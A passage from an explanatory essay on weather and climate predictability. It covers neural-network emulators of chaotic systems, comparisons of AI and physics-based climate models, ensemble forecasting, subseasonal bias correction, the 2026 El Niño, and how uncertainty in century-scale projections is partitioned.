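A computer can also learn the equations' behaviour from data. Pathak and colleagues (2017), in *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents from Data*, trained a neural network on a series of states from the Lorenz model and then let it run on its own output. The network followed the true trajectory for a while and then diverged from it, but it kept tracing the same two-lobed attractor, and its successive peaks of Z fell almost exactly on the curve that Lorenz had plotted in 1963. The network's largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.90, close to the true value of 0.91.

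The network had therefore learned the model's climate as well as its short-term behaviour. A second network, with one internal setting changed, also made good short forecasts, but its long-run behaviour did not resemble the Lorenz attractor. Good short-range forecasts therefore do not guarantee an accurate climate. Beucler and colleagues report a similar problem with ACE2, a learned model of the global atmosphere. The version with the smallest short-range errors during training did not necessarily have the most accurate climate in five-year runs. They suggest testing long runs during training and choosing the version with the best statistics.

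Very small errors may also grow too slowly in learned models, as they do in Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. This matters less for climate than for measuring the limits of weather forecasts, because a model can have the right averages even if its errors grow at the wrong rate. Changes in forcing are a more serious difficulty. Pathak's network had to reproduce only the attractor it had learned from, but a climate model also has to show how the statistics change under forcing that is absent from its training data.

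### AI climate models and warmer seas

*AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six research groups. Nearly all were trained on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2014 and then had to simulate the atmosphere up to 2024, with observed sea-surface temperatures and sea ice as inputs. The organisers did not allow CO2 concentrations as an input, because CO2 rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when particular events, such as El Niños, occurred.

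Most of the AI models reproduced average conditions in ERA5 more closely than a conventional physics-based model, GFDL-CM4. The comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5 and GFDL-CM4 was not. The AI models also responded realistically to El Niño. Their warming trends were less reliable, and most were at least somewhat too weak, even for the years in the training data. Three models clearly missed some of the extra warming after 2014, although they were given observed sea temperatures, which already reflected much of it.

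Henn and colleagues then raised all sea-surface temperatures by 2°C or 4°C. Physical models and theory indicate that the air over the oceans should warm by about the same amount and the air over land by more. Two of the AI models, NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM, gave roughly this result. Two others, which share much of their design, warmed but lacked the extra warming over land. The other three of the seven models compared (the eighth is a coarser version of NeuralGCM) warmed too little over the oceans and implausibly cooled over land.

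Calculating the large-scale flow from physical equations may have helped NeuralGCM-HRD. But DLESyM, a purely learned model, did about as well, so the physics cannot be the whole explanation. The models also used different placeholder values for sea-surface temperature over land, and some left those values unchanged when the seas warmed. Henn and colleagues found that this did not fully account for the differences in the models' results either.

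Using the same runs, Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles*, compared five of the AI models with five physics-based ones. They removed each model's long-term average and measured how much monthly land temperatures varied between runs of the same model, and how much the models disagreed with each other. The figures are variances, in squared degrees:

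| | Physics-based models | AI models | AI models, seas 2°C warmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between runs of one model | 2.84 | 2.37 | 2.60 |
| Disagreement between models | 2.18 | 0.73 | 1.42 |

The AI models agreed with each other much better than the physics-based models did, probably because they had all learned the same seasonal cycle from ERA5. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence that they are right. It also roughly halved when the seas were warmer, but the lower end of the uncertainty range for that figure is 0.78, so much of the added disagreement may come from a single model.

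The AI models also had milder extremes. The temperature threshold for their hottest one percent of months was more than 1°C lower than in the physics-based models, mostly because their seasonal cycle was weaker. The AI models varied slightly less than ERA5, while the physics-based models varied more than ERA5 and by a larger margin. The AI ensemble was therefore better calibrated for recent conditions, although it had the advantage of training on the data that Landsberg and colleagues used as the standard.

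### Teaching a network to separate causes

Including CO2 as an input does not solve the problem by itself. Beucler and colleagues describe tests of several versions of ACE2 trained on simulations by SHiELD, an American physics-based model, instead of observations. One version was trained on a simulation of recent decades, in which CO2 and sea temperatures rose together, so it could not learn to separate the effect of warmer seas from the direct effect of CO2. When researchers held CO2 at its 1979 level but let the seas warm as observed, this version warmed unrealistically little.

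A second version was trained on climates that had fully adjusted to CO2 at one, two, and four times the present level. It correctly reproduced the climate at three times the present level, which was not in its training data, including the increase in the heaviest rainfall. But it had not learned how one climate changes into another. When researchers abruptly quadrupled CO2, the simulated atmosphere reached its final, much warmer state within about 90 days, although the ocean beneath it should have taken far longer to warm. The extra heat had no physical source, so the model violated conservation of energy.

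The remedy was to add simulations in which CO2 varied at random while sea temperatures rose separately. A version trained on this broader set was better at separating the two effects in combinations it had not seen, and it needed about 25 percent fewer training samples than either earlier version. Observations cannot supply such data, because the Earth has only one recent history, in which the forcings changed together. The training data has to come from physics-based models, so the tests measure how closely a network imitates SHiELD. If SHiELD's clouds respond wrongly to warming, a network that imitates it perfectly will have the same error.

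## What forecasters can promise

Forecasters never have an exact starting state or exact equations, so they can offer only probabilities. They can give the chance of rain tomorrow afternoon, but for the 2080s they can only give probabilities for the climate that would follow from an assumed amount of greenhouse gas.

### Days to two weeks

In *Stochastic Dynamic Prediction* (1969), the American meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed calculating how the whole probability distribution of the weather changes, instead of following a single state. He derived equations for the average of each variable and for the variances and covariances, which measure how much the variables spread and how they vary together. He tried them on Lorenz's 1960 three-variable model and compared the results with 500 separate runs. The method needs nine equations for three variables but about 500 billion for a weather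 model with a million variables, so nobody could use it for real forecasts.

Cecil Leith analysed a cheaper method in *Theoretical Skill of Monte Carlo Forecasts* (1974), which was to run the model a few times from slightly different starting states. Suppose that the runs and the real weather are all random draws from the same distribution, with variance σ². A single run then has an average squared error of 2σ², because both the run and the weather vary. The average of M runs has an error of

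(1 + 1/M)σ².

Eight runs therefore give 1.125σ², already close to the minimum of σ². Estimating probabilities takes more runs. If the true chance of rain is 30 percent, the share of rainy runs is typically off by 16 percentage points with eight runs and by 6 with fifty.

In late 1992, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the US National Meteorological Center began producing routine ensemble forecasts. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble now has about 50 members on a 9-kilometre grid. The members' starting states differ by amounts that reflect the uncertainty in the observations, and forecasters add some disturbances chosen because they grow especially fast. The model also randomly varies uncertain parts of its physics, so that the spread of the forecasts reflects some of the error in the equations.

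Learned models need a different way to produce a spread. Beucler and colleagues explain that a network trained to minimize squared error predicts the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm might take either of two tracks, the network blurs it across both. Newer networks receive random numbers as an extra input and are trained to produce a good distribution instead of a good average. ECMWF began running one of these, AIFS-ENS, operationally in July 2025. It produces 51 forecasts on a 31-kilometre grid.

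Probability forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. It should rain on 30 percent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of rain. One dry day is almost no evidence of whether the forecaster was right. Even over 100 independent days, a calibrated forecaster would quite often see as few as 22 wet days or as many as 38.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, someone who gives a 30 percent chance every day is perfectly calibrated but tells people nothing specific about tomorrow. A good forecaster departs from the long-run frequency as often as the evidence allows, while staying calibrated. Forecasts that are calibrated for each place separately can also be wrong about how likely events are to happen together. If two towns each have a 30 percent chance of a flood, the chance that both flood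 could be anything from zero to 30 percent, which matters to an emergency service with one set of boats. Beucler and colleagues warn that the training of many AI ensembles does not guarantee realistic combinations of outcomes across places.

Leith's reasoning also provides a test. In a well-tuned ensemble, the typical error of the ensemble average should match the spread of the runs. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found a very good match for the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, but the spread in temperature about 1.5 kilometres up was too small. Errors grow faster from some states than from others, so a good ensemble should also show which forecasts to trust. To check this, they sorted the forecasts by spread. At day 6, forecasts with a larger spread had correspondingly larger errors, but at day 1 the relationship was much weaker.

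Haiden and colleagues report that the share of ensemble temperature forecasts with large errors fell from about 7 percent to 3 percent in 20 years. A large error is more than 5°C on a score that compares the whole ensemble with the temperature that occurred. ECMWF's main forecast of the position of a tropical cyclone's centre three days ahead is now off by slightly less than 150 kilometres on average, its best result so far. Rain forecasts are harder to improve. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, an upgrade in late 2024 cut ensemble errors in temperature and wind near the ground by 10 percent but raised the skill of rain forecasts by only 0.5 to 1 percent.

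The AI models could forecast the broad flow of the atmosphere about eight hours further ahead than ECMWF's physical model with the same accuracy. That is roughly the lead that ECMWF's physical model has over those of other centres. The comparison dates from September 2025, and AlphaGalileo's *Significant update to ECMWF’s key forecasting systems IFS and AIFS* announces a later upgrade of both systems. Beucler and colleagues add that AI models can do worse than physical ones on record-breaking extremes, which are absent from the AI models' training data. A small average advantage is therefore no reason to switch off the physical models, which also supply the AI models with their starting states.

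In the summer of 2026, the warmest on record in western Europe, what forecasters could promise depended on how many weeks ahead they were forecasting. ECMWF's *Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to August 2026* (2026) compares weekly temperatures over France with the ensemble average at different lead times. Forecasts for the first week ahead followed all the rises and falls well. Forecasts for the second week predicted the timing of three of the four heatwaves but missed the one in August, as well as a cool spell between the first two. At longer leads, the forecasts correctly showed a warm summer but gave little idea of when the hottest weeks would come.

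Averaging an ensemble smooths out events that occur at different times in different runs, so individual runs may have contained heatwaves that the average doesn't show. But if those heatwaves fall in different weeks, forecasters can't use them to say which week to prepare for.

### Two to six weeks

Forecasters call this range the "predictability desert". ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) explains that after about two weeks the atmosphere has lost most of the information in its starting state, while the slow influence of the ocean and land is still weak. Much of the remaining skill comes from a few large, long-lasting patterns. One is the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a region of tropical storms that travels eastward around the globe over one to two months. Another is a sudden warming of the stratosphere over the pole, which can affect the weather below for weeks.

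Model errors are another problem, because a small bias at each step can add up over a month. *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues, 2026) introduces probabilistic bias correction (PBC) to reduce the effect of these errors. PBC adjusts the probabilities from an existing ensemble based on that ensemble's past errors, without simulating the atmosphere itself.

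It makes two corrections and averages them. The first compares the model's past probabilities for the same time of year with how often the events happened, and subtracts the difference. If the model has been giving a 30 percent chance to something that happens 20 percent of the time, the correction lowers its next forecast by 10 percentage points. The second is a linear regression at each place. It combines the model's forecast, the frequency over the previous 20 years and two recent weeks of observations, each multiplied by a constant chosen to best fit past data. Statistical forecasters used this kind of rule in the 1950s, and Lorenz tested it in Tokyo, but one of the predictors is now the output of a full weather model. When Guan and colleagues tried the corrections separately on ECMWF's physical model, the regression contributed more of the improvement over the standard correction.

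The forecasts cover average temperature, total rainfall and average air pressure for two periods, days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. For each place, five categories divide the past 20 years into equal parts, from the coldest fifth of weeks to the warmest, for example. The error of one forecast is

(F₁ − O₁)² + (F₂ − O₂)² + (F₃ − O₃)² + (F₄ − O₄)²,

where F₁ is the forecast chance of falling in the lowest category, F₂ the chance of falling in the lowest two, and so on. Each O is 1 if that happened and 0 if it didn't. The baseline is climatology, which always gives every category 20 percent. The skill score is the fraction by which a forecast reduces the baseline's total error, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than climatology, and a negative score is worse.

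A made-up example helps to interpret the scores. Suppose that in half of all weeks the forecast raises the chance of the warmest category from 20 to 30 percent and its neighbour to 25 percent, and lowers the coldest to 10 percent and its neighbour to 15 percent. In the other half, the forecast reverses these probabilities. If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, the average error falls from 0.8 to 0.735, a skill score of 0.08.

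Real scores are about that size. Between 2016 and 2024, ECMWF's physical model with its standard correction scored 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature. PBC raised this by 26 to 37 percent, to between 0.09 and 0.14. For rain, the score was near zero with the standard correction and roughly 0.07 with PBC. PBC improved scores over at least 89 percent of the map for every variable. Guan and colleagues retrained PBC every day using only data that would have been available at the time, so these results do not depend on hindsight, unlike the month-long GraphCast hindcasts.

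PBC also did well in ECMWF's AI Weather Quest, a live test in which teams submit forecasts every week before anyone knows the outcome. From September to November 2025, an entry based on PBC came first for all three variables in both periods, ahead of six forecasting centres and 34 teams. Its scores for rain were 0.06 to 0.07, while all six centres' own models did worse than climatology. One season has only 13 weeks, but over two seasons combined, the entry was also the only one to beat ECMWF's corrected model by a statistically significant margin on every measure.

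Some of the temperature skill probably comes from global warming. The baseline uses the previous 20 years, so its average is about ten years out of date. By a rough calculation, a forecaster who knew only that a place had warmed by 0.3°C over those ten years would score about 0.05 where weekly temperatures typically vary by 1°C, as they might in the tropics, and less than 0.01 where they vary by 3°C. A positive score therefore need not come from the starting state. Warming doesn't explain PBC's advantage over ECMWF's model, though, because that model also includes it.

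### Better odds and Lorenz's limit

The paper supports much less than its publicity claimed. Popular Science headlined the work as a possible "reliable six-week forecast" and added that the method "challenges 50 years of chaos theory". In MIT's announcement, *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out*, Winn (2026) says the technique doubled the accuracy of a gold-standard model and beat climatology at this range for the first time. The doubling refers to the average score of ECMWF's AI model, which rose from 0.03 to about 0.06. The physical model already beat climatology for temperature and pressure after the standard correction. The scores stop at day 32, well short of six weeks.

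Chaos theory does not rule out such results. The limit of two to three weeks applies to day-to-day weather, while PBC gives the odds for a weekly average, and those odds can shift even when nobody can predict the weather on a particular day. In the Lorenz model, two runs can be at very different points on the same lobe, so a forecaster may know which way the rolls are turning without knowing the exact state. A warm ocean can also change the odds for a whole season, as Lorenz noted in 1975.

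Judah Cohen, one of the paper's authors, told Winn that the atmosphere "likes to fall into these favorite patterns over and over again". He offered this as a reason to doubt the two-week limit. Recurring patterns are a good reason to expect some skill in forecasting averages, but we would also expect them from a chaotic system that stays on an attractor.

Reporters also confuse skill with predictability. MIT News' *A First Look At The U.S. Midterm Election Day Weather Forecast*, a summary of a Forbes article, describes PBC as a tool that could extend predictability beyond two weeks. Predictability is a property of the atmosphere, so correcting a model's bias doesn't change it. The correction improves the forecast's use of the available information. If a bathroom scale reads two kilograms too high, subtracting two makes the reading more accurate without adding any new information about the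 person being weighed.

The paper reports that in November 2025, the PBC entry indicated a cold outbreak in the eastern United States about four weeks ahead, which ECMWF's corrected model missed. One success is weak evidence, because a forecaster who regularly gives raised odds of cold will sometimes be right. The results for floods are better evidence. Across more than 2,400 floods, PBC improved the skill of ECMWF's forecasts of extreme rain by 76 to 92 percent. But the original skill was 0.04 to 0.06, so even the improved forecasts removed only about a tenth of the baseline's error. Forecasts with this much skill can justify moving supplies into a region, but not telling a town that it will flood.

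ECMWF started publishing experimental six-week forecasts from its own AI model in December 2026. The forecast for Christmas week, the fourth week, showed most of Europe about 1°C warmer than normal. The accompanying text called this "a shift in likelihood relative to climatology", which is the right way to describe a forecast that far ahead.

### Seasons to a decade

Beyond six weeks, nearly all the forecast skill that depends on present conditions comes from the state of the sea, snow and soil. The top 2.5 metres of the ocean store as much heat per degree of warming as all the air above them, and wind and waves keep a much deeper layer mixed.

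Klaus Hasselmann, a German physicist, explained in *Stochastic Climate Models* (1976) how this layer turns weather into slow changes. Let T be the departure of the sea temperature from normal. In its simplest form, his model is

T′ = −T/τ + random heating and cooling by the weather.

A storm cools the sea one week and sunshine warms it the next. If the effects of different weeks are unrelated, their total typically grows with the square root of the number of weeks, so after 16 weeks it is about four times the effect of one. The first term represents the extra heat a warm sea loses, which pulls T back toward normal over a time τ and keeps it from eventually drifting arbitrarily far. The model therefore produces warm and cool spells that last for months with no outside cause. It doesn't require a weather forecast, because it depends only on the typical size of the weather's effects, which is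 part of the atmosphere's climate.

The memory τ is the heat the layer stores per degree divided by the extra heat it loses per second for each degree above normal. A layer 50 metres deep stores about 205 million joules per square metre for each degree. If it loses an extra 20 watts per square metre for each degree above normal, τ is about four months. The best forecast for a time t ahead is today's departure from normal multiplied by e^(−t/τ). A sea that is 1°C warmer than normal now should therefore be about 0.5°C warmer than normal in three months and 0.05°C warmer in a year. If a layer ten times as deep lost heat at the same rate, τ would be more than three years.

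El Niño lasts longer than this simple model suggests, because the air and sea reinforce each other. The trade winds normally push warm water to the western Pacific. When the eastern Pacific warms, those winds weaken, and more warm water spreads east. Forecasters can use heat below the surface as an early sign, because it is usually greatest before and during the early part of an event.

The El Niño of 2026 followed that course. According to the US Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), unusually warm water began to build up below the surface in mid-December 2025, while most of the equatorial Pacific's surface was still cooler than normal. The surface warmed gradually from mid-April. The World Meteorological Organization's *El Niño/La Niña Update (November 2026)* (2026) reports that the event reached exceptional intensity between August and October.

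Later forecasts concerned how strong the El Niño would get. On 8 October, the Climate Prediction Center's *El Niño/Southern Oscillation (ENSO) Diagnostic Discussion* (2026) put the temperature index for the central Pacific at +2.1°C. It gave an 83 percent chance that the October to December average would reach +2.5°C, higher than in any event since 1950. Later that month, WMO's *Global Seasonal Climate Update for November-December-January 2026* (2026) forecast a departure of about +3.8°C for November to January. The WMO figure is not comparable with the American ones, because the American index subtracts the warming of the tropics as a whole.

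By 12 November the American index had risen to +2.5°C, as forecasters expected, but the Climate Prediction Center cut its estimate of the chance of a record to about 60 percent. On 3 December, WMO's *Record-breaking El Niño set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) declared the event the strongest since 1950. The two agencies probably differed because they used different indices. The American index's October-to-December average was still incomplete, and it could reach the threshold only if November and December together averaged about October's level.

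Forecasters should revise their probabilities when new observations arrive, so cutting the chance from 83 to 60 percent was not an admission of error. The outcome of one event cannot show whether either number was right. Forecasting in October that a strong El Niño would continue was fairly easy, but predicting its strength the previous winter would have been much harder because bursts of wind in spring can strengthen or stop a developing event. The WMO now gives an 80 percent chance that El Niño conditions will continue through March to May 2027, with the peak in December or January.

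The effects on land are less certain than the ocean temperatures. Xinhua's *Record-breaking El Nino set to continue until at least March 2027* (2026) reports that the WMO expects higher odds of above-normal temperatures over almost all land from December to February, and too little rain in parts of Southeast Asia and the Pacific. The Climate Prediction Center notes that such effects are more likely during a very strong event but "not guaranteed". A farmer can use those odds to choose a drought-tolerant crop, but not to tell which weeks will be dry. Seasonal forecasts can also miss disasters. Guan and colleagues note that long-range forecasts failed to predict the Kenyan floods of 2018, although forecasts a few weeks ahead gave a clear warning.

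Predictions for the next one to ten years use both the current state of the ocean, which changes slowly, and the expected response to rising greenhouse gases. Researchers test them by starting a model from the observed ocean in many past years and comparing the results with what happened. They then repeat the runs with the same greenhouse gases but without the observed starting state. Comparing the two sets shows how much the observed starting state improves the predictions. The improvement is usually clearest in the North Atlantic.

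Most of what forecasters can promise about global temperature depends on the forcing. Suppose the world warms by 0.2°C per decade and individual years vary around that trend by 0.11°C, as in the climate model run by Hansen and colleagues. If the years vary independently, the next five years have about a 92 percent chance of being warmer on average than the last five. Successive years tend to be alike, so the true chance is somewhat lower. Forecasters can't use the same reasoning to predict much about which of those years will be the hottest, because that depends largely on the next El Niño.

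### Decades to a century

Today's ocean temperatures help very little in forecasting global warming for the middle of the century and beyond, and the amount of greenhouse gas that people will emit becomes important. Nobody can calculate those emissions from physics, so climate scientists choose several emissions scenarios and work out the consequences of each. They call the results projections, to distinguish them from predictions of what will happen. Each projection is a prediction of the second kind, and together they help people choose between policies by showing what would follow from each choice.

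Ed Hawkins and Rowan Sutton separated the sources of uncertainty in *The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (2009). They took projections from 15 climate models under three scenarios and fitted a smooth curve to each run. The fluctuations around a curve represented internal variability. Differences between the models' curves under the same scenario represented model uncertainty, and differences between the scenarios' averages represented scenario uncertainty. If the three are independent, their variances add up:

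total = internal variability + model + scenario.

In the first decade or two, most of the uncertainty came from internal variability and model differences. The choice of scenario hardly mattered then, partly because the climate responds slowly, but by the end of the century it was the largest source of uncertainty in global temperature. Internal variability stayed important for longer in smaller regions, where there is less area to average over.

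Fitting smooth curves can count a slow natural fluctuation as part of the response to forcing. Flavio Lehner and colleagues repeated the analysis with seven large ensembles and newer models in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6* (2020). Averaging many runs of one model separates its response from chance without fitting a curve. They found that the original method worked well for the whole globe, with a possible bias below 20 percent, but that the bias could reach 50 percent for small regions such as the British Isles. The newer models also differed more from each other than the previous generation had.

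The IPCC's 2021 assessment allows a simple version of the same calculation. The table shows its estimates of global warming since 1850–1900 for low, intermediate and high emissions (the scenarios SSP1-2.6, SSP2-4.5 and SSP3-7.0). The last column treats the three scenarios as equally likely and uses the range for intermediate emissions as the uncertainty within each.

| Period | Low, intermediate and high emissions | Range for intermediate emissions | Share of variance due to the scenario |
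|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2040 | 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5°C | 1.2 to 1.8°C | 0% |
| 2041–2060 | 1.7, 2.0 and 2.1°C | 1.6 to 2.5°C | 28% |
| 2081–2100 | 1.8, 2.7 and 3.6°C | 2.1 to 3.5°C | 75% |

Most of the remaining variance comes from uncertainty about how strongly the climate responds, since a 20-year global average smooths out much of the internal variability. Better models and observations can reduce this uncertainty, but not the scenario's share, which depends on what people do. The percentages would change with a different choice of scenarios, and nobody has a sound way to assign probabilities to the scenarios. A statement such as "the world will warm by 2.7°C by 2090" is therefore incomplete without the assumed emissions.

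Nobody can check century-long climate projections the way forecasters check the chance of rain, because a century takes too long and happens only once. The evidence for them is indirect and includes the record of earlier global projections, basic physics and what scientists know about past climates. It supports the projected range of global temperature much better than projections of rainfall in a single valley.

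The same distinction applies at every lead time, and a reader can use it to judge a forecast before knowing how it turns out:

| Lead time | Legitimate promise | Promise to distrust |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a week | The chance of rain, frost or strong wind at a given place on a given day | Certainty about the exact position of a thunderstorm several days ahead |
| One to two weeks | The chance of a storm, heatwave or cold spell, with less and less detail about timing | The hour when rain will start on day 12 |
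| Two to six weeks | Slightly better odds than climatology for a weekly average | The dates of a heatwave five weeks away |
| A season | The chance that El Niño will continue, and the odds of a warm or dry season | The weather on a named day months ahead, such as a wedding |
| One to ten years | The chance that the average over several years will be warmer than before | The year of the next record, or the weather of a particular winter |
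| Decades to a century | A range for the change in averages and extremes under stated emissions | One exact figure with no scenario, or the sequence of wet and dry years in the 2080s |
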